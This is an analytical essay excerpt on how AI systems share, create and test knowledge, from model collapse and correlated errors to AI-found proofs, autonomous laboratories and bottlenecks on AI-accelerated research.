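Researchers can also reorder one network's units to match another's before merging the two. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) reports success in merging small networks trained separately on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. Language models have been harder to merge. In *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?* (2025), small GPT-2 models trained from scratch gained nothing from merging, even after the researchers matched their units.

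Models that can't share weights can still learn from each other's outputs through distillation. *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (2021) points out that the networks don't need to have the same structure, and that one form of distillation began as an analogy with how scientists learn from one another. Distillation loses some detail, as human teaching does.

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, measured this loss over many generations. He trained a simple word-prediction model on 30,000 words and punctuation marks from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, had it write a text of the same length, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. After twelve generations, only 20% of the rarer words were left, a loss explained by chance alone. A word that appears once in 30,000 has a 37% chance of being missing from the next text, and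 later models can't recover it once it is gone. For a word ten times as common, the chance of being missing is about 1 in 20,000. When 30% of each text was fresh text from the book, 75% of the rarer words survived.

Facts can also go out of date. Le gives a formula for the share of facts that a line of models will have right in the long run:

share right = F ÷ (1 − (1 − F) × accuracy of copying × (1 − C))

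If fresh data covers 20% of the facts in each generation, copying is perfect and 10% of the facts change each time, the models will be right about 71% of the facts. Without fresh data, that figure falls to zero. Models that inherited their predecessors' weights kept more knowledge while the facts stayed the same, but also kept more outdated answers once the facts changed.

Training on machine-written text can still work. Keeping all the earlier texts prevented the loss of rare words in Le's experiment, and the models that Roberts and colleagues improved with rewritten text also kept training on the originals. But someone has to supply new data. Le compares this to a paradox that the anthropologist Alan Rogers described in 1988. Copying takes less effort than finding things out, so it spreads until copied knowledge is so often out of date that people are no better off than if nobody had copied.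 If people ask chatbots instead of investigating for themselves, they also write less of the new text needed to train chatbots.

### Shared mistakes and similar ideas

A thousand identical copies of a model are a poor check on each other because they tend to make the same mistakes. Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. For two closely related models, the figure was 97%. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them.

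This limits what a group of models can gain by voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, below the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research on human forecasters put the figure at 0.1 to 0.3. If forecasters are equally accurate, a group of n is worth:

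n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) independent forecasters

Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.1 independent forecasters, while three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to only 1.2. Adding more such models could never raise that number above 1.3. The comparison is rough, because the human figure comes from different questions than the model figure, and an event that surprises everyone makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction.

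It is less clear how similar models are when they write freely. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested more than 70 models on open-ended requests and reported that they repeated both themselves and each other, mostly offering a river or a weaver when asked for a metaphor about time. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but the models also gave many less common images besides the weaver. The paper also found that 20% to 32% of answers expressing different ideas passed the original paper's threshold for similarity, just because they answered the same request. Changing the prompt produced more variety.

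Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't establish a hivemind, partly because the original study had no human answers for comparison. Rivers are a cliché for people too. However, a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim, Garg and colleagues, did include people and found that models' answers on creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did. Some narrowing therefore seems real, though better prompts can reduce it.

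### Groups of AI agents

AI agents that work on long tasks often leave notes for a successor, much as people do. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this on 56 small text games whose rules the agents had to discover. One agent played eight times and kept its whole history. Alternatively, eight agents played once each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. The rules of every game fit into such a note, but the last agent in the chain did only about as well as the single agent after four games. The chain lost 19% to 48% of the benefit of experience, depending on the model.

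Agents that received the full record did as well as the single player, so changing agents did no harm. The main problem was that each writer had seen only one game and the previous note, and some rules become apparent only after several games. When writers could read the full record, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it was greatest. Liu modelled the experiment on a 2021 study by Tessler and colleagues, in which chains of people improved almost as fast as individuals alone, although those people had two lives each. Machines can avoid most of this loss by keeping complete records, at least while the records fit into a model's context.

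Groups of models can also build up knowledge if they check it. In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, Zhuang (2025) had several small models solve mathematics problems, verify each other's solutions, store the ones that passed and train on them. Their scores rose by an average of 8.8 to 18.9 percentage points, depending on the test. Checking by other models contributed most to the gains. Mathematics suits this method because a wrong step is easier to spot than a wrong claim about history.

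In less structured settings, lasting records seem to matter more than the number of agents. The agents in *TerraLingua* (2026) lived for a limited time in a simulated world and left behind texts, which later agents extended into branching families of ideas. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had far more activity but no shared memory. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that Moltbook's agents formed no stable consensus and that none had lasting influence, though individual agents' posts stayed diverse. *TerraLingua* also cites research in which groups of language models innovated most when only some members could communicate. Electronic Specifier's *More connectivity does not always lead to more complex technology* describes a similar finding in people who had to invent a virtual remedy for a virus. If everyone sees the same solutions, they may stop exploring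 alternatives.

### How much of the limit is biological

Some people argue that human knowledge accumulates slowly mainly because people sleep, age and die, can't run copies of themselves, and have brains so limited that they must specialise. On this view, culture is how people cope with short lives and small brains, so a single AI could do what takes people a whole civilisation. Whether our ancestors succeeded through individual intelligence or through culture would then matter little, because machines needn't develop the same way.

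This argument is convincing about schooling. Every person has to learn from the beginning, whereas a developer can pay for pretraining once and copy the result. Developers have to pay again to train a new design from scratch, but that takes months for all the copies together, rather than the two decades each person needs. One model can also contain knowledge of both kidneys and chip design, which reduces the need for teams. AI systems will probably still learn from others, if only because most existing knowledge is in human writing.

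The argument is weaker about where new knowledge comes from. Rare words were lost by chance in Le's experiment, which can happen to any learner that works from samples, and evidence limits every kind of mind. In Henrich's model, extra pupils help because they turn out differently, but a million copies of one AI model differ much less than a million people. Developers could train more varied models, but merging works best between models that have barely diverged, so more variety would make it harder to pool what the models learn. Separately trained models could still exchange checked results, as Zhuang's did. They would then pass on knowledge largely through text, as people do, though much faster.

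## Forming new explanations

However fast machines share knowledge, something has to create it first. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, draws two conclusions about machines from his theory of how people create knowledge. He thinks no machine could have an explanation that people are incapable of understanding. He also thinks progress in today's AI is not progress towards a machine that thinks as people do.

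### Conjecture and criticism

Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism. Someone notices a problem and guesses at an explanation, which they and others then check for faults. A guess that survives is the best explanation available until someone finds a better one. On this view, people use data to reject bad guesses, not to derive theories.

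In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch adds that a good explanation is hard to vary. The ancient Greeks explained winter by the grief of the goddess Demeter, whose daughter has to spend part of each year in the underworld. A storyteller could replace Demeter with another god who has another grievance, and the myth would explain winter just as well. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year. Changing the details of that explanation would make it get the seasons wrong somewhere.

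Deutsch calls people "universal explainers" because he thinks anyone who can create explanations at all can in principle understand every explanation. He gives part of the argument in Patel's interview *David Deutsch*. The brain is a universal computer, meaning it could run any program given enough time and memory. Its hardware therefore limits people only in speed and memory, and they can extend both. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

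The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that some ideas may be as far beyond people as quantum mechanics is beyond apes, and that extra memory wouldn't help. Deutsch replies that any special piece of brain hardware affects the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals. An artificial device that computed the same signals could do the same job, so people could add whatever hardware they lacked. This supports his first conclusion, that people and artificial general intelligences (AGIs) would have the same range. In *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, a summary of one of Deutsch's talks, Siskin adds that AGIs would be people.

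The second conclusion depends on what Deutsch means by creativity, which requires more than impressive behaviour in new situations. A wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest steers around trees it has never seen before. Deutsch doesn't count this as creative, because a sophisticated program in the wolf's genes would make another wolf do the same in the same situation. People around a campfire who make up a story about a wolf are being creative, although this needs much less sophisticated programming. According to Siskin's summary, Deutsch even considers AI, as a kind of computer program, "the opposite of AGI". In a 2012 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, he argued that programmers can normally specify what a program should output and test whether it does, but nobody can specify an explanation that nobody has thought of yet.

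For the same reason, Deutsch doubts that anyone can test for general intelligence as they would test software. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations", not about turning prompts into output. We recognise people as general intelligences by their history of choosing problems and working on them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a test in which a future model, GPT-8, solves quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling gravity with quantum mechanics, and can explain why it picked that problem and how it found the answer. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him.

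### What universality leaves out

A universal computer can run any program eventually, but how long it takes depends on the program and the computer's speed. A courier who has to visit 20 addresses and return to the first has about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes. A person who checked one route a second would need about two billion years to find the shortest. A computer following the same procedure at a billion routes a second would need about two years. Deutsch accepts this limit and says that some problems of this kind would take longer to solve than the universe will last, but he treats speed as something people can always increase.

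Patel objects in the interview that nobody can easily expand the speed and memory of a brain. So far, people can add speed and memory only outside their heads. A mathematician with a fast computer still has to read what it produces, and she takes in tens of bits per second. External memory has a similar limit. She may in practice be unable to understand an idea with too many parts to hold in mind at once, even if she could work through it line by line with a notebook. A much-enhanced descendant might understand it, but that wouldn't help anyone alive today.

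Patel also points to differences between people. He says that between 21% and 24% of Americans fell into the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people struggle to add up a bank deposit slip, and he asks whether they could create a theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answers that a difference affecting so many people must lie in their software, meaning what they have learned and what they want. He gives the example of his own relatives, who had to migrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. Patel replies that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQ scores. Deutsch suggests that adoptive parents may respond to some unmeasured trait that the twins share. That is possible, but he offers no evidence for it. Even if he is right about what everyone could learn, people differ greatly in what they do learn within a lifetime.

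The argument from hardware also doesn't support his second conclusion. The chips that run language models are universal computers too, so if these models can't create explanations, the limitation must be in their software. Deutsch wrote in a 2012 essay that nobody yet understands how creativity works. If that is right, nobody can be sure that training has failed to produce any creativity, since evolution produced creative brains without anyone understanding how they work.

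### The claim that models only recombine

Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models have mastered induction and are quickly learning deduction, but that their structure makes them incapable of abduction. Induction means finding a rule in many cases, as when a doctor notices that patients with a certain rash usually recover within two weeks. Deduction means applying a known rule to a case, as when a doctor who knows that measles causes a rash expects one in a patient with measles. Abduction means coming up with a new hypothesis to explain an observation, as when a doctor suggests that a patient's symptoms come from an illness nobody has described.

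He published this in January 2026, before a run of mathematical results by AI. The computer scientist Donald Knuth had spent several weeks on an open problem when Claude Opus 4.6 solved it. In a note quoted by Willison (2026), Knuth welcomed an advance in "automatic deduction and creative problem solving" and said he would have to revise his opinions. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 major open problems. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, judged that theoretical computer science had progressed more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades, if the proofs held up. He added that the AI had solved less than 10% of the problems it received, so it must have attempted more than 3,700.

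One of the results was a faster way to multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. With the method taught in school, doubling the width and height of the tables multiplies the work by 2³, or 8. Researchers have been lowering that exponent since the 1960s. By August 2026 it was 2.37117, and OpenAI's method reduced it to 2.25, so doubling the size now multiplies the work by about 4.8. Bill Gasarch writes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that he expected either a further improvement or a long wait. He had never considered that someone might prove that 2.25 is the best possible exponent. OpenAI proved this in November.

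### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A host is deciding which guests to invite and has a list of conditions, such as "Ann comes, or Ben comes, or Carla stays away". Each condition has three parts, and at least one of them must be true. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any guest list meets all the conditions. With thirty guests, there are 2³⁰ possible lists, about a billion, and each extra guest doubles the number.

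Algorithms can do better than trying every list. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed a limit on how much better, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, every algorithm needs at least 2^(c × n) steps for n variables (here, guests), where c is a fixed number above zero. If c were 0.1, for example, every ten extra guests would double the minimum number of steps. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that researchers valued the hypothesis because it implied that many other problems were hard too, such as finding a group of people in a large network who all know each other.

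OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that its AI had refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time is roughly:

2^(constant × n × log log n ÷ √log n)

The part after n takes the place of c, and it keeps shrinking as n grows. Leaving out the constant and using logarithms to base 2, it falls as follows:

| Number of variables | log log n ÷ √log n |
|---|---|
| 2¹⁶ (65,536) | 4 ÷ 4 = 1 |
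| 2²⁵⁶ | 8 ÷ 16 = 0.5 |
| 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ | 16 ÷ 256 ≈ 0.06 |

For any positive c, the algorithm beats the hypothesized limit on large enough inputs, so the hypothesis is false. But the gain has no practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The algorithm also doesn't speed up the courier's problem, because translating routes into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

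Anthropic's AI had found its own refutation ten days before OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens (about 10 million words). Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

Both companies also produced versions in Lean, a language for writing proofs whose every step a program can check. Lean can't check whether a theorem matches what its author meant, so a valid proof might establish something slightly different. Szeider checked the theorem in OpenAI's version and found that it correctly states the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

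By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a follow-up proof that gave up some of the algorithm's speed for a simpler argument. Fortnow recommends O'Donnell's to anyone who wants to understand it. This supports Deutsch's first conclusion, because an AI found the idea and within days people could understand it, explain it and build on it.

The case is harder to reconcile with the claim that models only recombine. The model contradicted the prevailing assumption in its field by finding an algorithm that the hypothesis ruled out. It did have many existing ideas to combine. Anthropic's paper lists 92 references, from earlier work on satisfiability to the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. Two companies' models also reached the result independently within weeks of each other, which suggests that the necessary ideas were already available. But much human invention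 is recombination too, as Schimmelpfennig and colleagues argued. To show that recombination sets models apart from people, a critic would have to name a kind of novelty that people achieve by other means.

*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthroughs?") (Zhang, 2026) reports the economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan's view of an AI result from May that overturned an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He considers the result real conceptual progress because the AI introduced small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force. But he says it still combined ideas from the existing literature, whereas Einstein's breakthrough seemed to come from nowhere. Mullainathan's distinction is one of degree, since Einstein's ideas also had sources.

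A proof also may not explain its result. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls checking every step of a difficult proof as a student in 1985, but having no answer when his adviser asked for the intuition behind it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November, is an extreme case. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that it is 17 million lines of Lean. According to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages.

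A mathematician who spent an hour on each page and worked 2,000 hours a year would need 125 years to read the proof. Deutsch could reply that a proof this long isn't a good explanation and that someone may find a shorter one, as O'Donnell and Kintali did for 3-SAT. If nobody does, people will know that the hypothesis is true, and only their limited speed and memory will keep them from understanding why.

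### Research without a proof checker

Mathematics suits a machine that works by conjecture and criticism, because Lean, a program that checks proofs, can supply the criticism. A model may make thousands of bad guesses, and the checker will reject every faulty proof. Most research has no such checker, so the researcher has to judge which of her ideas are good.

Epoch AI tested models on this kind of work, using tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results by the standard they expect of people. In October the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A month later, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's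 level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This last weakness is serious on Deutsch's account, because a researcher who can't see what is wrong with her guesses can't improve them. The evidence comes from one small organisation that judged the work by its own taste, and Claude's score rose by 17 points between two versions. Still, the same generation of models that resolved famous conjectures did worse than ordinary employees at deciding what was interesting.

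### Deriving general relativity from what was known in 1911

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis proposed a test of whether an AI system can make a discovery of the highest order. Developers would train a model only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Physicists in 1911 already had his special theory of relativity and knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century (roughly a hundredth of a degree) more than Newton's theory could explain. They did not yet have the idea that gravity is the curvature of space and time.

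The test is attractive because so little evidence pointed to the answer. Zahavy uses the same example to argue that Einstein can't have found his theory by generalising from data, since there was hardly any. He thinks a language model could plausibly have worked out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions if given them, but not have come up with the assumptions itself.

Zhang describes several smaller versions that people have tried. One independent researcher trained a model on text from before 1900 and told it about experiments that classical physics couldn't explain. When he described the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to the idea of light quanta, but the model couldn't develop it and mostly failed. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person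 in a lift, which was a large hint towards general relativity. Another team trained a model on text up to 1930 and found that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, but some of the documents had the wrong dates, so the training text included later knowledge.

These failures are weak evidence about the best current models. Far less text survives from before 1911 than leading models are pretrained on, so the test partly measures how well a model learns from limited data. A model trained on modern text would have more data, but that data would include the answer. Mullainathan and his colleagues avoided this problem by training a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, but when they looked for the law it was using, they found a different, wrong one for each system. But this model was trained only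 on orbits, so the result doesn't show what a model trained broadly on science would do.

Passing would be strong evidence of creativity, but failing would prove little, since almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too. Passing would be weaker evidence if the testers told the model what to work on. By 1911, Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent and had begun looking for a theory based on it. A model given this problem would skip one of the hardest steps, seeing that Newton's very successful theory needed replacing.

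### Finding problems worth posing

People had posed nearly all the problems behind the mathematical results of 2026. Impagliazzo and Paturi wrote down their hypothesis 27 years before a machine refuted it, and Bernhard Riemann published his in 1859. The closest thing to an exception came in August. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a staff member asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but in the attempt it improved a longstanding result on a related question, the proportion of cases in which the hypothesis holds. Nobody had asked Claude to work on that question, though mathematicians already knew it well. Claude also doubted its finding at first and needed encouragement to continue.

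In 2022 Fortnow thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits that he failed to imagine it finding the proofs itself within five years. He has given up predicting what it will prove next, but he still believes that P versus NP, the most famous open problem in his field, needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own.

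These results don't rule out a machine learning to pose good problems, but training one to do so is difficult. A program can check a Lean proof as soon as it is written, so a model can practise on thousands of theorems and learn whether each attempt succeeded. But it may take decades to find out whether a question was worth asking. The Exponential Time Hypothesis turned out to be false, yet it was worth posing because for 27 years it helped researchers see how dozens of other problems were connected. If a model had proposed it in 1999, its developers would have waited years for any sign that it was a good choice.

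## Testing ideas against the world

A program can check a proof on its own, but it can't check whether a new drug prevents strokes, because the answer isn't in anything people have written down. Someone has to give the drug to patients and wait. If most new knowledge comes from tests like this, a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than people might still make discoveries only slightly faster than they do.

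### How far thinking can replace observation

*Limits to Learning* argues that data limits any intelligence, though it treats Go as an exception. In most fields, it says, thinking soon runs out of data to work with, and new data comes from trying things and mostly failing. Physicists could once gather enough data for a new theory in their back yards, but now they need equipment costing billions. Without fresh data, they can "ruminate endlessly without getting anywhere".

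The essay asks whether readers would rather have every research paper from the next fifty years or an IQ of 200. Most readers would probably do better with the papers, but the papers would contain other people's reasoning as well as their measurements. A fairer test of the argument would offer only the raw measurements.

One reader replied that intelligence includes how fast someone learns. The essay's author accepted that a bigger model or a higher IQ gets more out of the same data, but said the returns diminish quickly. The Chinchilla law broadly supports this for language models, but it describes learners that take whatever text their developers give them. A scientist chooses what to observe, and good choices can reduce the data needed by far more than a bigger model or a higher IQ can.

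Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 blood samples, exactly one of which contains a virus, and a test takes a day. Testing the samples one at a time would take about 500 tests on average. A technician who mixes drops from half the samples and tests the mixture can rule out 500 at once, and by repeating this with the remaining samples she can find the infected one in ten tests. She can also run ten tests on the same day if she numbers the samples in binary, which takes ten digits, and makes one mixture for each digit from all the samples that have a 1 in that place. The positive and negative results then give the 1s and 0s of the infected sample's number.

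No intelligence could guarantee an answer with nine tests, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 possibilities. It also couldn't have the answer before the day is over. The essay is therefore right that evidence sets a limit, but ordinary trial and error can fall far short of that limit.

Existing data may also contain more than anyone has noticed. Astronomers had known about the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit since 1859, and Einstein explained it in 1915 without any new measurements. The essay's author thinks someone else would have found general relativity within a few years if Einstein hadn't. Even if that is true, physicists already had the data and still needed the idea.

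### The arithmetic of a slow step

Suppose thinking takes up a share p of a project and becomes s times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

In computer engineering, Amdahl's law describes how speeding up one part of a process can save no more than the time that part took. Duraisamy applies the law to science in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*. For example, a ten-month project might have six months of thinking and four months of experiments. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, it takes less than two days, but the experiments still take four months, so the project is only about 2.5 times faster overall.

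| Share of the project spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |

Duraisamy guesses that AI could speed up about 90% of the work in pure mathematics, where an experiment may need only a laptop. In commercial aviation he puts the share at perhaps 30%, because manufacturers have to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours and convince regulators. At that share, aviation would progress only 1.4 times as fast, even with perfect AI. He notes that these rough estimates could change as AI improves.

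Drug development is also slow. Suppose a drug takes four years of design and planning, then six years of testing in animals and patients. Thinking 100 times faster would cut the total from ten years to just over six. A trial to find out whether patients stay healthy for three years has to last three years. However, most drugs that enter trials fail, and better judgement could lower the failure rate. If the success rate rose from one in ten to one in five, the same number of trials would produce twice as many useful drugs.

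The formula misses this kind of gain because it treats the amount of experimental work as fixed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a different formula, in which thinking can partly make up for a lack of physical resources:

research effort = thinking^0.7 × physical resources^0.3

The exponent of 0.7 comes from American data, in which labour accounts for about 70% of spending on research and development. With 100 times as much thinking and the same physical resources, research effort rises by a factor of 100^0.7, or about 25. If thinking took up 70% of a project's time, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only 3.3. The two estimates differ almost entirely because only the first assumes that better thinking can reduce the need for experiments.

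### Laboratories run by AI

Automation can make the experiments themselves faster. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes a rule for making that choice:

value of an experiment = expected usefulness of the result + η × expected information − λ × cost − κ × risk

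η, λ and κ are the weights on information, cost and risk. An experiment that probably won't produce a good result can still be the best choice if it rules out many possibilities at low cost.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the language model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* how this system looked for a cheaper way to make a fluorescent protein from cell extract, DNA and chemicals, without living cells. GPT-5 proposed recipes, robots mixed them in plates with hundreds of tiny wells, and an instrument measured how much protein each recipe produced. GPT-5 then analysed the results and designed the next round. Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 recipes. The best one cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous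 record of $698.

People still did some of the important work. In the first round, repeated measurements of the same recipe often varied by more than 40%, until the staff changed several of the solutions. Before the fourth round, they improved the DNA and the cell extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper that described the previous record. Performance jumped in that round, so the gain wasn't due to GPT-5 alone. But GPT-5 had already suggested several of the ingredients behind the paper's savings before it was given the paper.

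OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) states that in much of life science "the bottleneck is iteration", which autonomous laboratories are meant to remove. The project took six months, but its six rounds required only five days of incubation if each recipe incubated for the planned 20 hours and all the plates in a round incubated together. The rest of the time presumably went into running 480 plates, obtaining ingredients and fixing problems. More robots could shorten much of that work, but they couldn't shorten a trial that follows patients for three years.

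Larger facilities are on the way. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes one at Carnegie Mellon University with over 80 major instruments and mobile robots that carry samples between them. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a laboratory may be well integrated but limited to a narrow range of physical tasks, or dexterous but hard to connect to an AI agent. Automation also doesn't guarantee correct conclusions. After an automated laboratory called A-Lab reported making new materials, other chemists disputed whether the materials were new.

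### Choosing better experiments

A researcher can also save time by running fewer, better-chosen experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this ability, which they call experimental taste, on eight open-ended AI research problems, such as selecting training data or modelling human preferences. A person or a model described each experiment in words. Another AI, the same one every time, wrote the code and ran it on a single chip. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time.

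The researchers recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison:

efficiency = chip time the expert needed for a given score ÷ chip time the model needed for the same score

If an expert reached a score after 40 hours and a model reached it after 20, the model's efficiency was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so its true advantage could be small or large. Its attempts cost $282 on average, while an attempt by an expert cost $9,123, including salary. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

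This is good evidence for the reply that better learners choose better observations. In the project that was 60% thinking, making thinking 100 times faster gave a speed-up of about 2.5. If the researcher also needed 2.3 times less experimental time, the speed-up would be:

1 ÷ (0.4 ÷ 2.3 + 0.6 ÷ 100) ≈ 5.6

However, it would be a mistake to apply the figure of 2.3 to drug trials, because real research often lacks a clear score. The problems in TasteVal gave one, usually within ten minutes of a submission. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems even a drop that large could be due to chance.

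The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The best experts began by measuring how much a result changed when they repeated the same experiment, and they later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. None of the models' 540 solutions that the researchers classified had a major component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' solutions did either, so this may reflect the limit of 40 hours of chip time more than a weakness of machines.

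Extra thought may directly replace some experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking for up to 200,000 tokens at a time while it waited for results. It became 1.38 times as efficient and cost 53% more, although the gain was small enough to be due to chance. Reliable predictions would also make some experiments unnecessary. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions and earlier results. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from guessing that each score will equal the one before and the random error that no prediction could avoid.

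TasteVal gave the participants their problems, so it didn't test whether they could find good ones. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among the researchers themselves. Models therefore seem better at choosing experiments for a given problem than at choosing the problem.

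### Whether thought can replace computing power in AI research

AI research can be slower than mathematics because its experiments, though they run inside computers, need a lot of computing power. A test on a large model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. If AI systems take over the thinking, a shortage of chips for experiments could still slow their research.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily AI companies can replace one of these inputs with the other. They used a standard measure from economics, the elasticity of substitution:

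elasticity = percentage change in computing power per employee ÷ percentage change in wages relative to the price of computing

If the elasticity is above 1, more thinking can largely make up for a lack of chips, for instance through careful planning and small trial runs. If it is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra chips.

Whitfill and Wu studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got opposite results depending on how they measured computing. When they counted raw computing power, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58. Companies used more computing per employee as it became much cheaper relative to wages, which suggests that it can replace labour. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, the estimate was about zero, because those models grew so quickly that each full-scale experiment became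 more expensive. Which estimate is right depends partly on how much researchers can learn from small experiments.

The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. Whitfill and Wu co-wrote this later paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

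Cunningham and colleagues also examined whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress without more people or chips. In their model, this would require each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the gain per point since the launch of coding agents has been 9%, and it seems to be rising. That estimate leaves out improvements in choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that better choices could make each unit of experimental computing about 15% more productive per index point, which might be enough to cross the threshold. But their calculation assumes that AI runs all the research and that a trend measured on single chips also holds for the largest experiments.

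### Why research takes more effort than it used to

Even researchers who choose their experiments well may need more of them than their predecessors did. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) compared the growth that research produces with the effort that goes into it:

research productivity = growth rate ÷ number of researchers

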